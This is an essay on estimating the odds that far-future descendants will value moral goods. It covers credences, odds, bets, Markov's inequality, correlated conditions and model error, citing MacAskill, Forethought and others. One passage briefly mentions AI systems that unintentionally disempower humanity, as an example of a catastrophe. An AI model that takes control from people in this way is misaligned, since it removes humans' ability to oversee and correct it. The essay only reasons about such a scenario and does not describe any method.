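# How confident can we be about our descendants' values?

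## What does it mean to be confident about our descendants' values?

Human civilization, or whatever grows out of it, could last for millions or even billions of years, and philosophers who study the long-term future try to estimate how much that future is worth. Its worth depends on how long it lasts, how many lives it holds, and what the people (or other beings) in charge want. A civilization that fills a galaxy with misery, or with monuments to its rulers, may be worth little or less than nothing. So any estimate of the future's worth includes a forecast, stated or not, of what those in charge will value.

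Discussions usually start from two works. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, ended *On What Matters* (2011) with some reflections on whether human history will have been worth it, and wrote that our descendants might make the future "very good". Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, quoted Parfit and defended the thesis that, from a global perspective, what matters most is doing what is best, in expectation, for the general course along which our descendants develop over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. Beckstead did not claim great confidence in this thesis, only that most thoughtful people take it less seriously than they should. Parfit's "might" falls far short of "will", as Mogensen (2023) remarks in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, and assigning a probability is a way to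 specify how far short.

### One chance in a million

A forecaster who says there is a one-in-a-million chance that future agents will spend their resources on moral goods is claiming to be 99.9999% sure that they won't, although people who give such small numbers usually sound cautious. Whether she could know this depends on what her claim means, and most of its terms are vague in ordinary speech.

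*Future agents* are whoever makes the important decisions in the far future: humans, their altered successors, or artificial minds that descend from our civilization. Both a parliament of computer-emulated people dividing up the stars and a single dictator would count. Beckstead uses "our descendants" in nearly this sense, to cover any valuable successors we might have, not only *Homo sapiens*. But we shouldn't assume that the successors are valuable when we are forecasting how much good they will do.

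*Moral goods* are whatever is valuable for its own sake on the moral view under discussion. For a hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, pleasure is a moral good but money is not. A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone who knows only that a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. For questions as remote as our descendants' values, some philosophers prefer a range to a single number. The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an action has a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives and otherwise saves none, its expected value is five lives saved.

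The remaining term is *de dicto*. People aim at the good de dicto when they want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, gives the example of Alice, who helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing to do. If she would switch to something else on learning that it was better, she is aiming at the good de dicto. If she would carry on regardless, she just wants to help the poor. The difference matters for forecasting because people who don't aim at the good de dicto can still produce plenty of moral goods, as long as what they want happens to be good. So even if hardly anybody ever aims at the good de dicto, it doesn't follow that hardly anybody will create happy lives.

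People make forecasts like this one. Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) was a written debate on an online forum. Tyler John, a grantmaker with a doctorate in philosophy, wrote there that a civilization that spreads from Earth into space will attain "around 0.0001% of all value". He expects our descendants to use nearly all of the universe's energy, mostly on copies of themselves and on digital slaves. They could use it to realise vastly more value, but he thinks they "basically won't care at all" about doing so.

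John's figure is one part in a million, the same as the forecaster's, but his is a share of value and hers is a probability. The two are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same expected value. A future certain to reach a millionth of the best possible value has the same expected value as one with a one-in-a-million chance of being the best possible and otherwise worth nothing. The beliefs are still very different, because someone who accepts John's figure could also be quite sure that some agents will do a great deal of good in a region that is small by cosmic standards.

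### Four claims that people run together

"Future agents will spend their resources on moral goods" could mean any of the following:

- Some future agents will care about moral goods.
- Those agents will control a sizeable resource share, so that a sizeable fraction of all usable resources goes to moral goods.
- Most future agents will care about moral goods.
- The future will in fact be good.

We can consistently be nearly sure that some agents will care about moral goods and nearly sure that the future won't be good. Suppose, purely for illustration, that humanity ends up as 10,000 separate settlements with equal resources, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of caring about moral goods, independently of the others. The probability that at least one settlement cares is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. But on average only ten will care, so the expected share of resources held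 by settlements that care is one in a thousand, and the probability that most settlements care is practically zero. If a good future requires half of all resources to go to moral goods, there is almost no chance of one.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the settlements' values are independent. If one government or culture shapes all the settlements, the 10,000 draws become more like a single draw, and the probability that anyone cares drops towards one in a thousand. A forecaster may well have such a unified world in mind. But then much of her pessimism is about politics, specifically how many people get to decide and who they are, and she should defend it as such.

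John's exchange with Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the guests at Tremlett's symposium, shows how much the choice of claim can matter. MacAskill asked John for separate probabilities, including how likely people in general are to just converge on what's right. John put 10⁻⁸ on everyone coming to share his exact tastes without being forced to. He then added the chance of convergence if some kind of moral or theistic realism is true. He put 10⁻⁴ on realism and multiplied that by 0.2 for suitable starting conditions, 0.3 for convergence before other values become fixed, and 0.4 for people being strongly motivated by the right values. The total is about 2.4 in a million.

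John also estimated how likely it is that a significant minority would converge with him. He assumed a one in thirty chance that well-informed hedonists of his sort would all end up wanting roughly the same thing, and supposed that one in twenty of the elite would become such hedonists on reflection. He multiplied the two and got 1/600 of all resources.

John said that he was making these numbers up, and 1/600 is an expected share (one chance in thirty of getting a twentieth). But if value grows in proportion to well-used resources, 1/600 is about 1,700 times as valuable as the millionth he started from. MacAskill had only asked about a minority as well as about people in general. John granted that the question made him "a bit less pessimistic", though on his own numbers it should perhaps have made him a lot less pessimistic.

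"Sizeable" needs a number too. Forethought counts a minority as meaningful even if it is as small as about one person in a million, weighted by power, because a small group may be able to trade for much of what it wants. Others would consider a group that size too small to matter. Either usage is fine as long as the forecaster says which one she is using.

The claim that the future will be good differs somewhat from the other three, which are about motives and means, because it is about results. Everyone could share the same excellent aims and still fail to achieve them. Forethought lists several ways this could happen: evolutionary pressure might steer events without anyone really choosing, people might hold false beliefs about non-moral facts, or an earlier generation might have locked in the important decisions so that later generations can't undo them.

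Good results can also come from people who don't aim at them. Flight evolved more than once without any animal trying to bring it about, and the world got vastly richer while most people were trying to enrich only themselves and their families. If knowledge is valuable for its own sake, agents who want it only as a tool will still add to the moral goods in the world. The essay expresses doubt that this gets anywhere near the best possible future, which seems right because someone who wants to own as many books as possible will end up with far more of them than someone who finds it useful to be well-read.

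### Good by whose standard?

None of the four claims is definite until somebody specifies what counts as good. MacAskill gave the symposium a test case in which a very large population has very high well-being and is free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War is over and Earth is a natural paradise again, but the society never leaves the solar system and ends with the Sun in about five billion years. Our civilization could affect around 10²² stars, so if value grows in proportion to size, this society achieves less than one part in 10²² of what was possible. If value has an upper limit, and common sense is any guide to where the limit lies, MacAskill thinks the society is already more than halfway to it. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every detail of what will happen and still differ by 22 orders of magnitude on how much of the possible value it achieves.

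So the forecaster has to choose among broadly three standards. The first is her own present values. On the simplest kind of subjectivism, the view that moral claims depend on the attitudes of whoever makes them, calling one outcome better than another just means that she prefers it. This standard makes pessimism very easy. John told Tremlett's symposium that nobody else, or at most a handful of people, has exactly his values, and that tiny differences in what our descendants choose to make will lose nearly all of the value. When MacAskill asked whether he would still have his 2025 values in 2026, John said he was worried about this. If a forecaster may fail her own standard within a year, a minuscule credence that distant strangers will meet it is unsurprising and isn't much of a criticism of them.

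She can also use the values she would hold after reflection, once she had learned the relevant facts, heard the arguments and resolved her contradictions. According to Forethought, people kill about 200 million chickens a day. A future with a million times as many factory farms might look fine to someone who has never thought about chickens, but appalling to the same person after she learns what their lives are like. This standard still depends on who is reflecting, because two people may hold different values even after they have both reflected for a thousand years.

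Or she can mean the correct moral view, if there is one. Moral realists think there is, and that it doesn't depend on what anybody believes or would come to believe. By that standard, descendants whose values are very different from both her present and her reflective values could be right where she is wrong. Mogensen thinks our present values are "no doubt badly mistaken in various ways", though starting from them may still offer the best chance of a morally good future. On this view, whether future agents changed for good reasons matters more than how closely they resemble us.

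A forecaster who is unsure which standard is right has to include that uncertainty in her estimate. Suppose she gives 10% credence to the view that a solar-system paradise would be good enough and thinks that, if that view is right, there is a 20% chance of getting one. Her credence in a good future must then be at least 2%, which is 20,000 times her one in a million. MacAskill criticized John's estimate partly on these grounds, arguing that a value that low is hard to maintain for anyone who admits uncertainty about morality and about their own model of the future.

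### Why the answer matters

As Mogensen says, the case for giving weight to the risk of human extinction rests largely on how good the future would be if we survived. It doesn't rest entirely on that, because the deaths of everyone alive would be horrific in any case. Some philosophers are pessimistic enough to conclude that extinction may be better than survival. Todd May, whom Mogensen cites, thinks we should take seriously the idea that extinction would be morally desirable, given how much torment people inflict on animals.

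A forecast of our descendants' values affects how to divide effort between helping civilization survive and making its future better. Beckstead notes that an x% risk of existential catastrophe lowers the expected value of the future by x%, and that making the whole future better by the same fraction is worth just as much. Teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might be one way to do that. Suppose, using Forethought's illustrative figures, that civilization has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of what it could. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the maximum. Removing every risk to survival would raise that to 10%, while getting our descendants to achieve 20% of what they could, with the risks unchanged, would raise it to 16%.

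MacAskill (2025) makes roughly this argument in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* He thinks that survival alone probably gets us a small fraction of the value the future could have. He put that fraction at under 1% in an earlier book and now puts it at 5% to 10%, which makes survival at least five times as valuable as he used to think.

The comparison comes out differently if the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or very good to one specific degree, because then we can only shift probability from the bad outcome to the good one. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this assumption as the main defence of concentrating on existential risk. One argument for the assumption is that society will very likely converge on a near-best form in the long run. That is also a confident forecast of our descendants' values, and it needs as much evidence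 as a pessimistic one.

It also matters whether anyone can change our descendants' values. Extinction is permanent, but values drift, and Andreas Mogensen worried in Tremlett's symposium that efforts to improve them would lose their effect over time unless some kind of lock-in (values or institutions becoming fixed for a very long time) preserved the improvement. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's gut feeling was that extinction is at least as likely. The forecaster with her one chance in a million therefore also needs a view on whether values can be changed. If she thinks that future agents will ignore moral goods whatever we do, then survival is worth less by her estimate, but work on values is no more promising. If she means only that they will ignore moral goods on the present course, then changing that course may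 be the most valuable thing anyone could work on.

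## What confidence does a small probability imply?

Going from 99% confidence to 99.9999% takes about twice as much evidence as going from 50% to 99%, even though the change in percentage is much smaller. This is easy to see once we convert the percentages into odds, which compare how likely a claim is to be false with how likely it is to be true. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that future agents will spend their resources on moral goods puts the odds at 9 to 1 against.

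Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, evidence multiplies odds. If an observation is twice as likely when a claim is false as when it is true, it doubles the odds against the claim. So we can measure a forecaster's confidence by counting the doublings between even odds and their final odds.

| Credence that agents will pursue moral goods | Implied confidence that they won't | Odds against | Doublings from even odds |
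|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 99% | 99 to 1 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 999,999 to 1 | 19.9 |

If a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, each head you see doubles the odds that it is two-headed. After seven heads in a row, your credence that it is fair is just below 1%. You need twenty in a row to get below one in a million. A forecaster who starts at even odds about our descendants' values needs evidence as strong as those twenty heads to reach the same confidence, and the pieces of evidence must be independent. If two of her arguments rest on the observation that people are selfish, she can't count that observation twice.

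She doesn't have to start at even odds. Her claim might be so specific that 1% is a fair starting point, and then she needs only about 13 more doublings, but she should be able to justify starting there. The table shows only how much she is claiming to know. It doesn't show that she is wrong, because tiny credences are sometimes easy to justify, as with a lottery ticket.

### Staking a billion pounds to win two

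Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who has worked at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, makes the same point with a bet. Replying to a critic of longtermism, roughly the view that the long-run effects of our choices matter most, he considers the hypothesis that humanity spreads into space and 10²⁴ people exist in the future. Anyone whose credence in this is below one in a billion should be willing to stake £1 billion against it to win £2, because their expected loss is less than £1 and their expected gain is almost £2. Thornley thinks a credence that low is extremely overconfident.

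His hypothesis is about the number of future people rather than their values, and a credence that is absurd for one question might be fine for the other. But the conversion from probability to bet works for any claim. The one-in-a-million forecaster should be happy to stake £1 million to win £2 on future agents ignoring moral goods. For someone at 1%, the equivalent stake is £100, which seems much less absurd.

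She might refuse the bet for reasons unrelated to her credence. Nobody alive could collect, and losing £1 million would ruin most people (Thornley assumes, just for illustration, that every pound matters equally to the bettor). To avoid both problems, suppose an infallible oracle lets her choose between two offers that put none of her own money at risk. She can get £100 today if our descendants will devote most of their resources to moral goods, or £100 today if twenty tosses of a fair coin will all land heads. If she prefers the first offer, her credence that our descendants will do this is higher than about one in a million, even if she says it is lower.

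### A chance of everything, or a sure share

None of this applies to a forecaster whose small number is a share, like John's millionth of all value. A 1% chance that all resources go to moral goods, a certainty that exactly 1% do, and a 10% chance that 10% do all give an expected share of 1%. But someone who assigns the 1% chance is 99% confident that agents won't pursue moral goods, while someone who is certain of the 1% share should assign that outcome a probability of zero.

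Estimates of the future's value usually obscure this difference. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a set of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, uses a common scale on which extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. The scale values other futures by comparing them with gambles between those two. A future is worth 0.01 if having it for sure is as good as a 1% chance of the best feasible future and a 99% chance of extinction. Because the scale defines the sure future and the gamble as equal in value, we can't tell from the number alone which one a forecaster has in mind.

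If value grows in proportion to resources, 1% of the resources is worth 0.01, on a scale where having all of them is worth 1. But if a galaxy full of happy people is already nearly as good as things can get, a guaranteed 1% share of everything we could reach might be worth close to 1, while a 1% chance of getting it all would still be worth only 0.01.

### What an expected value commits you to

Even if we don't know the probability distribution behind an expected value, we can use it to limit how likely a very good future is. Suppose a forecaster puts the future's expected value at 1% of the value of the best feasible future, and that no future is worse than extinction, which has a value of zero. Call a future *mostly great* if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and let *q* be the probability of such a future. Mostly great futures contribute at least *q* × 0.5 to the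 expected value, and all other futures contribute zero or more. So *q* × 0.5 can't exceed 0.01, and *q* can't exceed 2%.

This is an instance of Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity V that can't be negative:

P(V ≥ a) ≤ E[V] / a

The forecaster is therefore committed to at least 98% confidence that the future won't be mostly great, even if she has never thought about what our descendants will want.

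A low probability of a mostly-great future doesn't imply that the future has a low expected value. Someone can give a mostly-great future only a 1% chance and still put the expected value at almost half of the maximum, if she thinks all the other possible futures would be worth 0.49 of it.

The 2% is also only an upper bound, and the real probability can be much lower. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a toy model in which the future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected value with N factors is 2⁻ᴺ, which is about 0.03 for five factors. A future at the 99.9th percentile of the five-factor model has a value of about 0.48. If we treat that future as the best feasible one, the expected value is about 6.5% of its value. Markov's inequality then limits the chance of a mostly-great future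 to at most 13%, but the chance in the model is only about 1.5%.

MacAskill defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so by definition there is a one-in-10,000 chance of doing at least that well. If value can't be negative, the expected value of the future must be at least one ten-thousandth of that future's value. A forecaster who puts it at one millionth must therefore be measuring against a higher standard, such as the best future the laws of physics permit, or have different credences from the ones used to set the percentile, which MacAskill imagines as much better informed than ours.

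All these limits assume that value can't be negative. Without that assumption, the forecaster could give a 50.5% chance to the best feasible future and a 49.5% chance to one as bad as the best is good. The expected value is 0.505 − 0.495, or 1% again, but now she thinks a mostly-great future is more likely than not.

If there is some limit to how bad things can get, we can still bound the chance of a mostly-great future, though less tightly, by measuring value from that limit instead of from zero. If the worst possible future is worth −0.1, an expected value of 1% allows up to an 18% chance of a mostly-great future. If the worst is −1, it allows up to 67%. Forethought finds it very implausible that badness has any lower limit in principle, since it always seems possible to make a hellish world worse by making it bigger. So a low expected value might come from fear of cruel agents rather than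 doubt about kind ones, and we shouldn't read it as confidence about moral goods until we know which.

### Are futures either near-best or near-worthless?

We could conclude much more from a low expected value if every future were worth either almost nothing or almost the maximum. The expected value, as a share of the maximum, would then roughly equal the probability of a near-best future, so a value of 1% would mean about 99% confidence that the future will not be near-best. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested something like it in support of his rule of thumb that altruists should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

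What hangs on it is clearest in a case that Forethought made up to test the rule. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarianism would make civilization 5% less valuable at all later times. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do. Moving from a baseline b to an action x changes the expected value by

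(Pₓ − P_b) K_b + Pₓ (Kₓ − K_b)

The left-hand term is the gain from safety, here 1% of K_b. The right-hand term is the change in quality, here a loss of 5% of K_b. The world government therefore makes things worse by 4% of K_b, but Bostrom's rule recommends it. If Dichotomy were true, a 5% loss would be impossible, and the rule would be safe to follow.

One argument for Dichotomy is that society will converge on a near-best form, which is a forecast about moral reflection. Another is that value has an upper limit and most surviving civilizations would get near it. Forethought replies that the limit would have to be low enough for most futures to approach, but high enough that we aren't nearly there already, because otherwise the long-term future wouldn't hold much more value than the present. And if alien civilizations have already produced a lot of value, anything we add covers only a short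 stretch of the levelling-off curve, which is roughly a straight line.

The defence that matters most for small probabilities is that the best uses of resources may be vastly better than the rest. In Forethought's version, uses close to the most efficient produce on average over 1,000 times as much value per unit of resources as other positive uses that are likely to occur. A future without the best uses would then be nearly worthless by comparison.

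People sometimes support this by pointing to how many things agents could want. *My take on What We Owe the Future* gives 95% credence to an existential catastrophe if AI systems unintentionally disempower humanity, because optimizing for most possible values leads to worlds with almost no value. Forethought warns against inferring what is likely from what is possible. Almost no arrangements of matter are working cars, but General Motors still produces cars. The warning applies strongly to descendants who choose their own aims, but less so to AI systems that took over by accident, since nobody successfully chose what those systems would want.

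There is little direct evidence. In one survey, respondents compared the most intense experience of their lives with the second most intense, and over half said it was at least twice as intense. This is some evidence of a wide range, but getting from a factor of two to 1,000 takes about nine more doublings. On the other hand, the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too. But this may apply only within one kind of experience, so holding your newborn child could still be enormously better than eating ice cream.

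Forethought also asks readers to choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with ten neutral years otherwise. If the guarantee seems better, as it intuitively does in most gambles of this kind, then the best possible experience isn't more than 1,000 times as good as the best we know. But the guarantee may seem better only because we can't imagine the alternative well enough. Evolution didn't select for maximum happiness, so much higher peaks may exist. Forethought remains agnostic about whether they do, which seems right given this evidence.

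### A thousand to one

Small shares of resources matter more if the best uses of resources are 1,000 times better than other uses. Suppose each unit of resources aimed at some moral good yields 1,000 units of that good, and each unit used for anything else yields 1 by accident. Our forecaster is 99% confident that nobody will aim at this good. She assigns the remaining 1% to a future in which people who aim at it control a tenth of all resources.

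Per unit of resources, she should expect deliberate production of 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1 and accidental production of 0.999. So about half of the good she expects comes from a scenario that she is 99% sure won't happen. Rounding the 1% down to zero would roughly halve her estimate.

At a credence of 10%, deliberate production would be about ten times as large as everything made by accident. At one in a thousand it would be a tenth as large, and at one in a million it would be negligible. Going from one in a thousand to one in a million takes ten more doublings of evidence, but it only lowers the total from about 1.1 to about 1.0 times the accidental amount. A forecaster who only wants to estimate the future's value doesn't need to claim the extra confidence.

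The example also counts against Dichotomy, which requires that either nearly all resources or almost none go to the best use. A future in which a tenth of all resources go to the best use has about a tenth of the maximum value, so it is neither near-best nor near-worthless. Forethought makes this objection in general terms, arguing that different groups may divide up space and that a single person may divide her budget between herself and others.

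### How chains of conditions produce tiny numbers

People often arrive at a tiny probability by multiplying. A forecaster might say that for our descendants to do a lot of good, they must survive, avoid tyranny, find the right moral view, care about it, keep control of their resources, and learn to make what they value. If she gives each of these six conditions a 10% chance, she gets one in a million. Twenty conditions at 50% each give about the same result. No single step sounds extreme, so it's easy to miss that the product implies 99.9999% confidence that our descendants won't do a lot of good.

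Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent, or if each probability already assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. Conditions like these probably share causes. Suppose civilization has a 10% chance of turning out wise, and each of the six conditions has a 90% chance if it does and about a 1.1% chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has a 10% chance on its own, but the probability of all six is now 0.1 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.3%, which is 53,000 times as large as before. Shared causes have a similar effect on the twenty conditions. If each has a 90% chance in a wise civilization and a 10% chance in a foolish one, and the two are equally likely, the probability of all twenty is about 6%.

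The toy model of value as a product behaves similarly. With five independent factors, the expected value was 1/32. If a single draw determines all five, it is 1/6.

Correlation between steps can raise an estimate only so far, because a chain can't be more probable than its least likely step. Tyler John's chain for convergence under moral or theistic realism began with a credence of 10⁻⁴ in realism, so its probability can't exceed 10⁻⁴, however closely the other three steps are connected. A critic should therefore challenge that credence directly. Correlation can also lower an estimate. If the patience that helps people find the right moral view also makes them lose out to hastier rivals, then meeting one condition lowers the chance of meeting another.

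A chain also describes only one route to a good future. Forethought considers futures in which most people with power aim at the good, in which a minority does and trades with everyone else, and in which good results come about without anyone aiming at them. A forecaster who shows that the first is very unlikely still has to add the probabilities of the others.

### MacAskill's change of mind

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the value of the future at under 1% of its potential, assuming we survive. About three years later, he put it at between 5% and 10%. Some of the arguments that later went into *Convergence and Compromise* brought him closer to 10%, and he lowered his estimate slightly after studying them in more depth.

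The table shows what each figure implies if value can't be negative. Its last column follows MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), which compares making a surviving civilization's future as good as possible with removing every risk to its survival. The column assumes an 80% chance of survival, as MacAskill does in his main illustration.

| Expected value given survival | Highest possible chance of a mostly-great future | Implied confidence that it won't be mostly great | Gain from a perfect future, relative to gain from certain survival |
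|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | Under 2% | Over 98% | Over 396 times |
| 5% | 10% | At least 90% | 76 times |
| 10% | 20% | At least 80% | 36 times |

So in 2022 MacAskill was committed to at least 98% confidence that even a surviving civilization would fall short of a mostly-great future. Once his estimate was 10%, he was committed to only 80%. Arguments alone had lowered the minimum odds from 49 to 1 to 4 to 1, a factor of about 12. A forecaster whose estimate is one in a million might ask how far arguments she hasn't heard yet would move her.

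Although the estimate varies, the practical conclusion holds in all three rows: in principle, making the future better could gain far more than making it safer. On the 80% and 10% figures, raising the future's value from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all risk to survival. MacAskill admits that improving the future may be much harder than making it safer, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly equal priorities.

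We shouldn't read the 5% to 10% as his credence that future agents will pursue moral goods. He could accept that figure and still be quite sure that some agents will pursue them, as long as he expects those agents to control a small share or to lose much of what they want in bargaining.

### Does this give too much weight to negligible probabilities?

If we always multiply value by probability, a large enough prize can outweigh any certain benefit, however small the chance of winning it. Philosophers call this well-known problem *fanaticism*, and someone might suspect that a calculation in which a 1% scenario supplies half the value is an example of it.

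A 1% probability isn't negligible. Few people would board a plane that had a 1% chance of crashing. We convert probabilities into odds and bets to test whether a forecaster can justify her near-certainty, not to persuade anyone to act on a remote possibility. She needs to justify it whatever she thinks about small chances of enormous prizes.

The suspicion is fair when the credence is very small. Deliberate production would have to be ten million times as efficient, rather than 1,000 times, for a one-in-a-million chance of a 10% share to match everything produced by accident. Someone who chose that ratio to keep the scenario important would be reasoning like a fanatic.

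Forethought describes how this can happen gradually. Someone might be unsure whether the best uses of resources are ten times better than typical ones, or 1,000 times, or 100,000 times. Each step multiplies the stakes by 100. Unless her credence also falls by a factor of 100 at each step, the most extreme view she can think of will dominate her estimate, and there is always a more extreme one. Physical limits on how much value a unit of resources can produce should stop this eventually, but perhaps not before the numbers become absurdly large. The problem also depends on how she compares value across moral views. It arises if she assumes, say, that a stubbed toe is equally bad on all of them, but not if she assumes that the best possible outcome is equally good on all of them. Philosophers haven't agreed on which comparison is right, or on whether such comparisons make sense at all.

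A forecaster can check her estimate by deleting every scenario to which she gives less than, say, one chance in 10,000, and calculating again. If the estimate drops sharply, it depended on scenarios too remote for her to estimate their probabilities with any reliability. The 1,000-to-1 example passes this test easily, because its 1% scenario stays in.

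## When is a very small probability justified?

A lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49 has 13,983,816 possible picks, so someone with one ticket should be more than 99.99999% confident that it won't win the jackpot. Near-certainty is justified in that case, and a forecaster who assigns a one-in-a-million chance to future agents pursuing moral goods could say that her case is like the lottery.

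The lottery credence is justified because we know how the machine works and because the claim is so specific. The balls are alike in size and weight, so every set of six is equally likely, and the ticket covers just one of nearly 14 million sets. Similarly, any exact sequence of twenty coin tosses, whether all heads or a mixture, has a probability of one in 1,048,576, yet one of these sequences must occur.

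People sometimes test extreme confidence by asking whether the speaker could make a million equally confident statements and be wrong only about once. *Advancing Certainty*, an essay on extreme probabilities, mocks this test by pointing out that a million statements, at one every ten seconds, would take months without food or sleep, and the exhausted speaker would surely slip up somewhere. The test is easier to pass with lottery tickets. If you buy a million different tickets and predict that each will lose, there is a 93% chance that you are right every time. Someone forecasting our descendants' values can't check her confidence this way, because she can't watch a million civilizations grow old. She has to rely on an argument, which could be wrong.

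### When the argument might be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for tiny probabilities. The three were researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and they were interested in scientific reports on possible catastrophes. If a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, they point out, that is only the chance given that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

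P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the argument would explain it far better than such an unlikely accident.

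Now take our forecaster. Her argument gives a one-in-a-million chance that future agents will pursue moral goods. She is 95% sure that the argument is sound, and if it isn't, she would put the chance at 10%. Her credence should be

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. That is 5,000 times the figure she started with, and the odds against fall from 999,999 to 1 to only 199 to 1. Nearly all of the 0.5% comes from the possibility that she has made a mistake, so a more extreme argument wouldn't help her. If it gave one in a trillion instead, her credence would still be 0.5%.

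The same problem arises with much more ordinary predictions. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes an imaginary election model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Even someone who knew nothing else about the election should be significantly less confident than that, because election models go wrong much more often than once in a billion times. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when speaking about the risk of a disaster at a particle collider. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is vastly greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

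A 5% chance of a serious flaw seems, if anything, too low for an argument about the far future. Ord and colleagues collected some evidence on how often careful people get things wrong. Journals in one large biomedical database had retracted about six papers in 100,000, but by one statistical estimate the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Even that is only a lower limit on the share of flawed papers, since many are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though mostly in rounding and copying. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in perhaps 1% to 2% of cases, even though they have every reason to be careful. An argument about the far future has no data to check it against and far fewer people trying to find its mistakes.

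Errors can enter through the background theory, through the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or through the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was producing heat inside it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out what one kind of lithium would contribute, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. A forecaster who multiplies six probabilities of 10% to get one in a million could easily make a mistake in her model too. If the six conditions share a cause, the answer can be about 5%, as we saw earlier, even though every input is right.

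Long arguments are especially vulnerable to error. One analysis of an American collider put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter at under two in a billion per year, but the argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The safety case did have a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe an Earth that hadn't survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, they still found a risk of under one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in an argument doesn't always mean that its conclusion is wrong.

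The best remedy is to have several independent arguments for the same conclusion, since all of them must fail before it is in doubt. If our forecaster has three, each with a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three fail is about one in 8,000. With a 10% fallback, that still adds about 12 in a million to her credence. She needs a fourth argument to get this below one in a million, and it would be hard to find four that share no assumptions.

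More uncertainty can raise or lower a middling probability, but it tends to raise a probability of one in a million, because almost any figure that replaces it will be higher. For the same reason, uncertainty tends to lower extremely high estimates, such as an optimist's 99.9999% confidence that our descendants will do good. Ord and colleagues apply this point to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and we should take reports at face value, the report's one in a billion still becomes about one in ten million.

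### A narrow target has no floor

Our forecaster could reply that the result depends on the 10% fallback, which she has no reason to accept. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the lottery machine doesn't work as we think. This shouldn't give a ticket-holder any hope, because she has no idea which numbers a faulty machine would favour. Even if the argument for fairness fails, the ticket-holder's credence in winning is still one in 13,983,816, so the formula gives that same figure overall, however little she trusts the machine.

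Model error therefore raises a tiny probability only if the event would be more likely in the cases where the argument fails. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* makes the related point that uncertainty is not evidence. If you don't know how probable something is, the right figure could still be one in 100, one in 10,000 or one in a million. Ord and colleagues accept something similar about trivial actions. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but without any plausible way for that to happen, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

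In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that strong, specific claims about the long-term future should get a tiny probability by default, and that anyone who wants to assign a larger one needs to argue for it. He imagines a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he could comfortably give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. We could make countless strong claims about the long-term future, and most of them exclude one another. At most 100 mutually exclusive claims can each have a probability of 1% or more, so nearly all of them must have much less.

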